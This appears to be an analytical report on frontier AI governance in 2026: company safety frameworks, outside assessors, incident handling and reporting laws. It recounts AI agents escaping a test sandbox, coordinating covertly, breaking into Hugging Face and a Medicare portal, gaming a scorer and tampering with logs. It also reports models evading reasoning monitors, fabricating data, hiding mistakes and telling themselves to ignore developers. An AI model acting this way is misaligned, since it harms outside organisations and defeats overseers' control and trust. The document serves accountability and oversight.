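thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. That is uncomfortably close to one of Jain's two reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The replacement may still be much more honest than the model OpenAI shelved. To check whether it cleared the bar that GPT-6.1 Astra missed, outsiders would need to see both models' scores on the same tests.

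GPT-6.2 Astra had also got worse in other ways. OpenAI saw that it resisted jailbreaks less well and adjusted its refusals in response. The model also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI responded partly by planning to limit who could use the version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests. At launch, only a smaller group with separate approval would get it, under a programme called Daybreak Red.

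The review also rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement, the first time OpenAI had released a model at that level. The rating could not have blocked the release, because the framework requires only security controls at High. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring and containment for internal training, beyond what the framework required. Its threat analysis includes the possibility that a model working as a research assistant could alter test code or results unnoticed, and that staff would then rely on them when approving future models. thezvi credited OpenAI for admitting the rating and called its steps "not nothing", but did not expect them to be enough if it mattered most.

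OpenAI has started preparing for a model that is Critical in biology by working through four representative scenarios. If it settles on a standard before any model crosses the threshold, the rule will never force it to halt. That would be a good outcome if the standard is demanding, because the rule is meant to make the company prepare in time. But a weak standard would also end the duty to halt.

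### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place, whatever its competitors were doing. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment for cases where Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic argued that a careful developer that stops development alone may leave the world less safe, because its rivals would continue and those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The developer that stopped would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic now relies more on publishing its safety plans and Risk Reports.

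The argument has some force, because if a company would break its promise as soon as a rival pulled ahead, it is more honest to withdraw the promise in advance. But the old commitment gave Anthropic's staff a strong reason to finish safeguards on time, since a late safeguard could delay a model. The argument also depends on rivals ignoring a pause. A public pause by a leading developer might instead make it easier for others to slow down, or for governments to ask them to.

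The new condition may rarely apply. According to thezvi, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same in November on a capability index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. If the index is a fair guide, neither company has a significant lead, and Anthropic's policy would not commit it to pausing even if its safeguards were inadequate.

If stopping alone would put any developer at too great a disadvantage, the remedy is for several to agree to stop together. On 31 August, Anthropic called for industry-wide coordination on the pace of development, The Straits Times reports, and Pachocki endorsed shared safety standards three days later. Neither company has to wait for such an agreement before releasing its next model.

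### Who checks the decision from outside

The terms on which outside assessors work limit how strong their checks can be. The table lists those terms for the main checks on OpenAI.

| Check | Who chooses the assessor? | Who controls publication? | Can a finding stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | OpenAI writes it | OpenAI | No, because it comes out with the release |
| Staff complaint | OpenAI investigates | OpenAI, with no promise to publish | Only if leadership or the board acts |
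| Outside tests | OpenAI decides whom to give access | OpenAI in the system card; some testers also publish their own reports | Only by persuading OpenAI |
| Longer-term assessments inside OpenAI | OpenAI signs the agreements | Goodfire will publish its findings; the other assessors' rights are unclear | No such power reported |
| US government preview | The government, if OpenAI offers the model | Not clear | A request has limited one release |

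**System cards** help outsiders criticise a decision that OpenAI has already made. The company published Astra's on the day of release, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is also dated the day its model launched. Later, in September, OpenAI revised Astra's card, correcting scores from a wrongly configured health test and removing a potentially confusing chart of how often models reason about how they will be graded. OpenAI may also redact its published findings to protect safety or intellectual property, so a careful reader may still lack important information.

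Changes to the framework itself are also hard to follow. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi warned readers not to rely on OpenAI's own list of changes in version 2, because it was incomplete.

**Staff complaints** can draw on information that readers of a system card don't have. Employees can ask for a summary of SAG's recommendation, so one of them could notice that leadership had released a model against SAG's advice. The framework allows such a release, so it would not be a violation. When an employee reports an actual violation, OpenAI promises to investigate and take "appropriate and proportional corrective action", but it does not promise to delay the release in the meantime.

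Outside testers' findings can contradict the company's without changing its decision. OpenAI's biology tests showed GPT-6.2 Astra slightly behind its predecessor at the High level and making little progress towards Critical. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements, according to thezvi. SecureBio saw gains in some areas and losses in others. SAG is supposed to consider all the evidence, but the framework has no rule for conflicting findings, such as using the more worrying result until someone explains the difference.

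Testers may also finish too late. On 28 September, 25 days after Astra's release began, AISI published its finding about unauthorised supply-chain attacks. The next day, OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card to cover "dots", a new line of always-on agents powered by the model. AISI had not tested the released product with all its safeguards on, but its finding was a good reason to ask how an agent that runs all day would behave.

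### The four assessors working inside OpenAI

In November OpenAI signed agreements that give outside evaluators much deeper access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

- **Apollo Research** will study whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. It will see selected models, some of them unreleased, along with training data, flagged behaviour and records of interventions.
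- **METR** will carry out separate assessments of alignment and monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems, will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will have researchers at OpenAI to analyse models during training runs.

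Depending on the task, the assessors can use saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and question the engineers. This should ease the lack of access and time that limited Astra's outside tests. Assessors who study a training run can also find problems while OpenAI can still change the model and before customers are waiting for it.

Their independence is less certain. OpenAI chose all four, and it says the work supports its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between leading AI companies and the US government. OpenAI also says that public reporting is part of the purpose and that reports will follow. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish its findings. ITPro doesn't mention whether OpenAI can edit or delay a report, or whether an assessor can publish one over the company's objection.

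ITPro does not report that the outside assessors have any power to stop a release. An assessor that found a serious problem would have to persuade OpenAI to wait, and the pressure on OpenAI would come mainly from the prospect of the assessor publishing its findings. If OpenAI could hold the report back until after the launch, most of that pressure would disappear. A fixed publication date, or a requirement that OpenAI answer serious findings before release, would make the assessors much harder to ignore without giving them a veto.

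So far, the US government has had the clearest outside influence on an OpenAI release. According to the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI showed officials its plans and the models' capabilities before launch. At their request, it began with a limited preview for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Astra also went through a voluntary White House review. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that officials asked for no changes to its safety measures, according to Yeni Şafak.

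## Finding, reviewing and reporting incidents

When a company approves a release, it predicts how the model will behave and whether the safeguards will work. An incident suggests that one of those predictions was wrong. In the incident review, staff work out what happened, stop it, decide whom to tell and fix the cause. They also have to reconsider their earlier judgement of the safeguards.

OpenAI has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan for this purpose, and outlines it in its Frontier Governance Framework.

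| Step | What the outline calls for | What it leaves to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Automated monitoring, reports from staff and users, notice from regulators or the press | How much activity to monitor |
| Triage | Staff decide whether the event is a safety incident, grade its severity and alert the right teams | The grades, and what belongs in each |
| Containment | Response teams limit the damage "if necessary" | When to stop a model or a test |
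| Root cause | Staff establish the cause, scope and impact | Whether any outsider checks the findings |
| Notification | Staff work out whether a law requires a report, or whether other outreach is advisable | When to tell a victim if no law applies |
| Repair | Longer-term fixes, and a written retrospective if needed | Whether to test the fixes |
| Reopening | A new risk assessment and an updated report, if an event materially undermines the grounds for accepting a model's risks | What counts as "materially" |

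In the outline, OpenAI promises to meet "required deadlines" but does not say how many days they allow. It promises the reopening step only for models subject to the EU AI Act. It bases any official report on the investigation and repair work, so a full report comes late in the process.

### Incidents without a release

Some incidents happen before any release, and OpenAI handled one of them fairly well. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff a model trained for very long tasks. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured, so OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

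The reopening step worked as it should here, because the original tests had missed something and OpenAI changed them before letting people use the model again. OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026, the same day its staff found evidence that the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

### The Hugging Face break-in as a review

The agents behind that attack were taking the ExploitGym hacking test with some safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release caused most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

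| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The activity continues |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and responders trace it to the hacking test | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that someone has taken administrator-level control of an internal service | OpenAI takes the service offline and makes repairs; hacking tests resume on 7 July |
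| 11–13 July | OpenAI notices nothing as its agents break into Hugging Face | The attack runs its course |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an AI agent it cannot identify | OpenAI asks the next day, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A tool flags unusual activity inside OpenAI's network | Staff investigate and begin shutting down the test |
| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere | OpenAI tells Hugging Face, and the public a day later |

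OpenAI's staff first saw a sign of trouble 55 days before they connected it to an attack on anyone else. They missed the break-in itself but caught later activity against OpenAI's own systems, and made the connection by comparing evidence with the victim, Hugging Face. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 events without knowing which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

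One reason for the delay was that OpenAI's existing monitors, AI systems that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, mostly covered coding work by staff rather than training and tests. OpenAI's later replay suggests that its expanded monitoring would have raised the alarm in time.

But better monitoring would not have changed the decision of 27 June. The alert went off, responders found the message board and traced it to the right test, and staff let the test continue. That decision is understandable, since a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking. On 5 July responders opened a security incident and fixed the flaw they had found, but the leaders of incident response did not realise that agents in supposedly separate tests were working together. OpenAI has one response plan for AI safety and another for cybersecurity, and concedes that agents' behaviour does not always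 fit the usual categories of either. It also accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) states more bluntly that the company missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

Containment took longer than stopping one test. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked away the weights, but on 29 July they found another version still running, with little traffic. Stopping a model also does not remove what its agents have left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model regained administrator access using material left by earlier agents.

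### What OpenAI and METR each concluded

OpenAI concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face while trying to pass the test, after inferring that the site might hold solutions to their tasks. The company also blames unexpected coordination between agents, training that rewarded persistence, and security controls that were not independent enough of one another.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises by two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt writes that agents found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task within four hours. The agents then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheat, and some tried to tamper with logs. METR concluded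 that the attack seemed mainly intended to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

This difference affects how OpenAI should fix the problem. If the agents were looking for answers, the company could solve much of it by keeping answers where agents can't get them. If they were trying to get the scorer to accept a cheat they already had, the company has to change what its training rewards, because agents will find something to attack wherever a scorer can be fooled.

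By missing the signals in May and leaving the activity alone, OpenAI may have helped cause the attack. It trained the research model while agents had the message board and unintended internet access, so the model may have learned during training that both were useful. This is an inference from the dates, and testing it would require reviewing the training runs.

The investigators quote one agent that considered another agent's uploads malicious and took no part. This suggests that at least one agent had enough information to recognise what was happening, but it is weak evidence about the others.

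The question of reopening applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, because customers were already using it. OpenAI pointed to the product's safeguards, which the version in the attack had lacked. In preliminary experiments, the normal product set-up cut the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test to less than 1 per cent of its previous level. That is a fair reason to keep the product on sale. The mistake was judging the test environment to be secure, and the Preparedness Framework did not require a Safeguards Report for a test.

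### Which rules changed

OpenAI said in August that it was adding a procedure for misaligned models to its incident plan. Escalation triggers will include attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and bypassing another company's security. The procedure will also specify who can pause work, isolate systems, notify those affected and approve a restart. If it had existed in May, the message board and the forbidden internet access should both have led to escalation. OpenAI was still defining the severity levels when it published the plan, so outsiders cannot yet tell what response the two incidents would have received.

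The rule about pausing within 30 minutes may turn out to be more important. On 27 June, the default was to keep the test running, but staff now need a reason to continue a test after a serious alert.

OpenAI has also built a way to enforce such a pause. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes Control Room, a central system for research work that the company announced on 9 November. It works as follows:

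1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment or a test, and the job receives an identity number from Control Room. If the job involves agents, it must be linked to an approved safety case.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends its number to the software that runs the model.
3. That software checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a person or a monitor has ordered a stop, Control Room refuses, and the model produces nothing more for that job.

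The stop takes up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions for a short time instead of checking them for every request. OpenAI is working to cut this delay to zero. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* adds that the company continually checks whether anyone is running models outside the system. That check could have found the version that staff overlooked until 29 July.

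CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only once Control Room receives the order to stop. If the whole response takes an hour, those 35 seconds are about 1 per cent of it. A monitor can also order a stop directly, which would save far more time than eliminating the 35 seconds. OpenAI has not published independent test results, the number of jobs it has stopped, or the share of stops that were false alarms. Control Room cannot reach anything an agent has already left on someone else's computer.

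### The Medicare portal

The search for past misconduct that followed the Hugging Face incident found an earlier case from June, when OpenAI asked an internal agent running without the usual safeguards to research medical spending in Australia. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and read public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, calling the impact "relatively minor".

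Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. All dates in this table are in Australian eastern time.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
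| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a security flaw | 88 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | 97 |

The delay is usually given as 84 days, from 18 June to 10 September. That count uses universal time for the date the agent entered the portal but Australian time for the September date. In a single time zone, the delay is 83 days.

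OpenAI did not know about the breach for up to 54 of those days, then knew for at least 29 days before telling the Australian government. It could shorten the first delay by monitoring more of its training and tests, but the second only by reporting before it knew everything. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) relays OpenAI's explanation that it wanted to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and its admission that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

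OpenAI added to the delay by sending the notice to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff checked it once a day and found the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. The government was responsible for the delay in informing the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator, who learned of the breach nine days after the email. Albanese also wanted to know why government systems had not detected the breach (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

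### Would a legal deadline have helped?

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. The EU code of practice sets deadlines that depend on the harm. The next table uses 12 August, the latest date on which OpenAI could have become aware of the Medicare breach, as the assumed start of every reporting period.

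| Rule | When the clock starts | Time allowed | Deadline in this case | Would the duty have applied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days | 27 August | Almost certainly not |
| New York | The developer determines that an incident occurred | 72 hours | 15 August | No, because the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | The developer learns that its model was involved | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August | Doubtful |

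Even under the longest of these deadlines, OpenAI's email would have been two weeks late, but getting the deadline period to start is the harder problem.

California's definition covers four kinds of incident. The first two are theft of or tampering with model weights, and loss of control of a model. Both count only if someone dies or is injured. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The definition does not cover an agent reading non-public files on a foreign statistics site.

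Under the EU code, developers have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The Medicare case comes closest to the cybersecurity category, but OpenAI could argue that the breach was not serious and that the code did not cover an internal agent operating in Australia.

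The Hugging Face attack is a stronger candidate under both sets of rules. It was plainly a serious cybersecurity breach. The attempts to tamper with logs would also be relevant under California's deception clause. The clause exempts behaviour that a test was designed to bring out, but ExploitGym was designed to bring out hacking, not the deception of OpenAI. It is debatable whether the attack showed enough added catastrophic risk for the clause to apply. If it did apply, and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, the company's report to the state was due by 4 August.

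Services Australia would not have received a warning under any of the three rules, because developers report to authorities in California, New York or the EU. The time limits for reporting also don't start until a developer is aware of an incident, so a company that monitors less may have longer to report. Regulators could partly correct for this by requiring a minimum level of monitoring. They could also start the time limit when the company should reasonably have known about the incident, which might have been 27 June in the Hugging Face case.

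### OpenAI's voluntary targets

Outsiders exposed another case before OpenAI did. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged a day later that it had not disclosed the episode, and promised rules for reporting misaligned behaviour. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Reuters found that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. The Next Web adds that the incident does not fit neatly into the EU code's categories of security breaches and serious harm.

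*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the rules OpenAI announced on 16 September. Any employee can flag a suspected case, which safety and alignment staff then assign to one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations take longer, with no stated limit. Employees who want to disclose an incident but are overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

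With the rules, OpenAI disclosed six incidents:

- An unreleased model from the Astra family wrote instructions into its own working summaries, including directions to ignore messages from developers. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
- During its training, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to conceal mistakes, invent missing historical data and hide mismatches between sources.
- A model looked for other people's exposed access keys and tried to use disposable email accounts. When it still could not get the earnings data it needed, it made the data up.
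- On two occasions, in October and January, models uploaded task material to public file-hosting sites without asking.
- Models in separate training exercises exchanged requests and answers through a shared internal service.
- Agents working together put a workbook on public hosting sites, despite instructions to use only local files.

Most of these probably would not count as critical safety incidents under California's definition, so the voluntary rules cover a lot of misconduct that the law does not. The oldest incident had happened about eleven months before OpenAI disclosed it. Disclosure under the voluntary rules also helps other developers, who can look for the same behaviour in their own models.

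The rules are weakest in the cases where a victim most needs prompt notice. If staff had put the Medicare case on the six-day track on 12 August, OpenAI would have published it by 20 August, or by 28 August on the twelve-day track. But a break-in at another organisation would probably go on the track with no time limit, which is generally for complex cases that involve third parties. OpenAI says that it may give an initial notice before an investigation is complete. It would be better to require that notice whenever its agents enter someone else's system without permission, because the victim may need to fix a flaw long before OpenAI can explain why its agent used it.

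The company also decides which track applies, and this can cause delay even without bad faith. A team that is unsure of the facts has an honest reason to choose a larger investigation, and that choice removes the deadline.

### Anthropic's test incidents

Jose and Thomas note that Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their agents reached outside systems. Anthropic disclosed its first group of cases on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports that the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model. The tests were misconfigured and dated back to April. Mythos 5 also published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

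The oldest of these cases had therefore gone undisclosed for about three months or more, much like the Medicare breach. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident on 9 September, according to the Reuters article *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (September 2026). Anthropic halted cyber evaluations by outside parties and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

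Anthropic's failures seem to have begun with mistakes in setting up the tests, while OpenAI's agents in July defeated controls that were in place. Setup mistakes are in principle easier to fix. But fixing them solves only part of the problem, because a model that attacks real organisations because a test was set up badly might do the same when a customer makes a similar mistake.

These disclosures do not show which company has the worse record. A company that searches its old logs thoroughly will find more incidents than one that does not, and nobody has published comparable figures for how much each company searched.

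### Checking whether a repair worked

OpenAI's repairs of 5 and 6 July appear to have fixed the flaw responders had found. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had used a different flaw to get back on the internet. A technician who checked the repairs would probably have approved them. Finding the remaining problem would have required giving the agents a similar task in the repaired environment and watching closely to see whether they looked for another way out.

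In September, a configuration error gave a model in training limited internet access, which partly tested the later repairs. Containment had failed again, but this time OpenAI's monitor caught the activity, and the company kept training of its most capable models on hold until 1 October.

OpenAI now plans to test its research environments regularly with its own models, and says that SAG and the board's safety committee have reviewed the fixes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks independent investigators should establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests that narrower ones could supply the basic facts sooner.

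The METR and Redwood investigation was of the narrower kind, and OpenAI set some of its limits. Wijk and colleagues covered events from 26 June to 13 July, while OpenAI defined the incident as running from 7 to 13 July. The first warning signs appeared in May, before both periods. The investigators state that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, which is reassuring about the material they saw.

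A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and asked for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence". The NTSB, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, can begin an investigation without the airline's permission, whereas METR needs permission from the AI developer.

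## What the law requires of developers, and what governments can check

METR needed OpenAI's permission to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, but a legislature can give public officials powers that do not require a developer's permission. Lawmakers have been cautious about granting such powers. The main American laws require a developer to publish its own safety policy, and penalise the developer for breaking that policy or making false statements about it. The European Union goes further and lets officials examine a model themselves.

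### How a published promise becomes enforceable

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The act's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

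The framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets its capability thresholds, when it applies safeguards, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages risks from using models internally. The act leaves the content to the developer. It does not set a maximum level of risk or list capabilities that would require a halt. But once the developer has published its rules, the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

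Suppose a developer's framework promises that outside biologists will test every model that might help someone make a pathogen. California does not require such a test, but if the developer skips it, the developer can be fined for violating its own framework. If the framework promised only to "consider" outside testing, skipping the test would probably not be a violation. This is the main weakness of the approach, because a company's lawyers have good reason to replace firm promises with vague ones.

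The act also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about how well they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework shows how these rules might apply. Its listed security measures include continuous monitoring and sandboxes that restrict outgoing network access by default. OpenAI published it on 28 May 2026, two days after one of its teams saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. The Attorney General could argue that the description was misleading, or that OpenAI was not following it. OpenAI could reply that "by default" allows for failures and exceptions, and that the people who wrote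 the document did not know what the other team had seen. A court would have to decide whether the statement was reasonable.

### Who must do what

The table compares California's act with New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Large developers, defined in much the same way as in California | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
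| What they publish or file | A framework, a report with each new model, summaries of internal risk assessments, incident reports | A framework and incident reports | Technical documentation and incident reports; under the code, also a framework and a report on each model |
| Who may inspect | Nobody, under the act itself | A new state office oversees developers, but there is no routine audit | The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate models |
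| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

California's computing threshold includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can cross it by continuing to train an older model. Smaller companies that cross it must publish basic information about each model, report critical incidents, and avoid making false statements about catastrophic risk, but the act's fines apply only to large developers.

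The EU's maximum fine is much larger than California's, which is $1 million per violation. For a company that only just counts as large under California's law, that is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million in the EU, and California would have to prove 600 violations to fine it as much. The size of a Californian fine is therefore unlikely to deter a leading developer. Publicity and the cost of a lawsuit are probably stronger deterrents.

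### What California's officials get to see

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. Reporting on internal use is useful because the worst incidents of 2026 happened before any release. However, the office does not receive the underlying evidence, and the act exempts the summaries from public records requests.

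A developer can use a system card as its report on a new model if the card covers the required points and comes out no later than the model. The developer may redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the unredacted text for five years. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish yearly reports that combine and anonymise the details of critical incidents.

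California came close to requiring audits. After Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he convened a group of experts, and an earlier version of SB 53 drew on their advice (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The committee reports that this version would have required independent auditors to check every year whether developers complied with their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow.

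The enacted law requires a developer to describe its approach to outside assessment and disclose how far outsiders were involved with each new model, but not to let anyone check whether it followed its framework. This is a serious omission in a law that depends on companies keeping their own promises.

Reports from employees partly make up for the limits on what governments can check. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they go to the Attorney General or a federal authority. They must reasonably believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who complained monthly updates, and share complaints with directors at least quarterly. If an employee shows that a complaint contributed to a punishment,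 the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the complaint.

An OpenAI employee who thought the company had broken its legal framework would therefore not have to rely on OpenAI to investigate itself. But most engineers don't assess catastrophic risks as part of their job, so they have only the more general protections of California employment law.

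By early October 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom had signed two more bills meant to strengthen safeguards and an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that some members of Congress have proposed requiring developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits.

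Federal politics could also weaken the state rules. President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. SB 53 also lets California accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of the state's own if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent.

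### What the European Commission can do

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The code of practice describes one way to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show compliance by other means.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules through its AI Office. Officials can request documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model themselves or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can demand access to the model for these evaluations, including its source code. It can also require the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall it.

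None of the American laws in the table contains a power comparable to the Commission's, but the European system does not require approval before release. Developers that follow the code send the AI Office a report on each model around the time of release. The Commission would normally intervene after a model was on sale, and it cannot keep a company from using a model in a research cluster in California.

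### Why OpenAI wrote a second framework

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework serves as both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary that the EU code calls for. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in the United States, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible in the EU. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes, so the people answerable to European regulators are not simply the executives who approve a release.

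OpenAI says it keeps two documents because they serve different purposes. It wants to use the Preparedness Framework to develop its own methods, with its own definitions and without the computing thresholds that laws rely on. It says the other document applies the relevant parts of that approach to specific regulatory obligations. This separation is reasonable, because a company might want to test a dangerous model that falls below a legal threshold.

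The separation also affects what California can enforce. SB 53 penalises a developer that fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", and OpenAI has designated the Frontier Governance Framework as that framework. Only the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The closest provision in the Frontier Governance Framework allows OpenAI to approve a model for continued development and internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable.

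If OpenAI broke the halt rule, the state would therefore struggle to fine it for breaking its framework. The state could argue that the legal document incorporates parts of the Preparedness Framework, since OpenAI says the two together set out its practices and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves a deployment. The ban on false statements may be a better route, because it covers a developer's statements about managing catastrophic risk wherever they appear.

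The wording of OpenAI's legal framework differs from that of SB 53. The framework gives more than 50 deaths as an example of the harm it covers, while the act counts deaths and serious injuries together. A cyberattack that killed 30 people and seriously injured 40 would meet the act's figure but not OpenAI's. OpenAI introduces its figure with "including", so it may mean to cover such an attack, but copying the act's definition would have made that clear.

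There is a similar gap for internal use. The act mentions evasion of oversight as one example of the risks from using models internally, but it is the only such risk OpenAI covers.

The legal framework also has three tiers for loss of control, which have no direct equivalent in the Preparedness Framework. In the middle tier, a model is about as capable as an expert at long, complex tasks and can reliably evade several detection methods, including monitors that read its reasoning. In the highest tier, a model can work alone for long periods on most complex projects and do them better than the best human experts, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is escaping human control.

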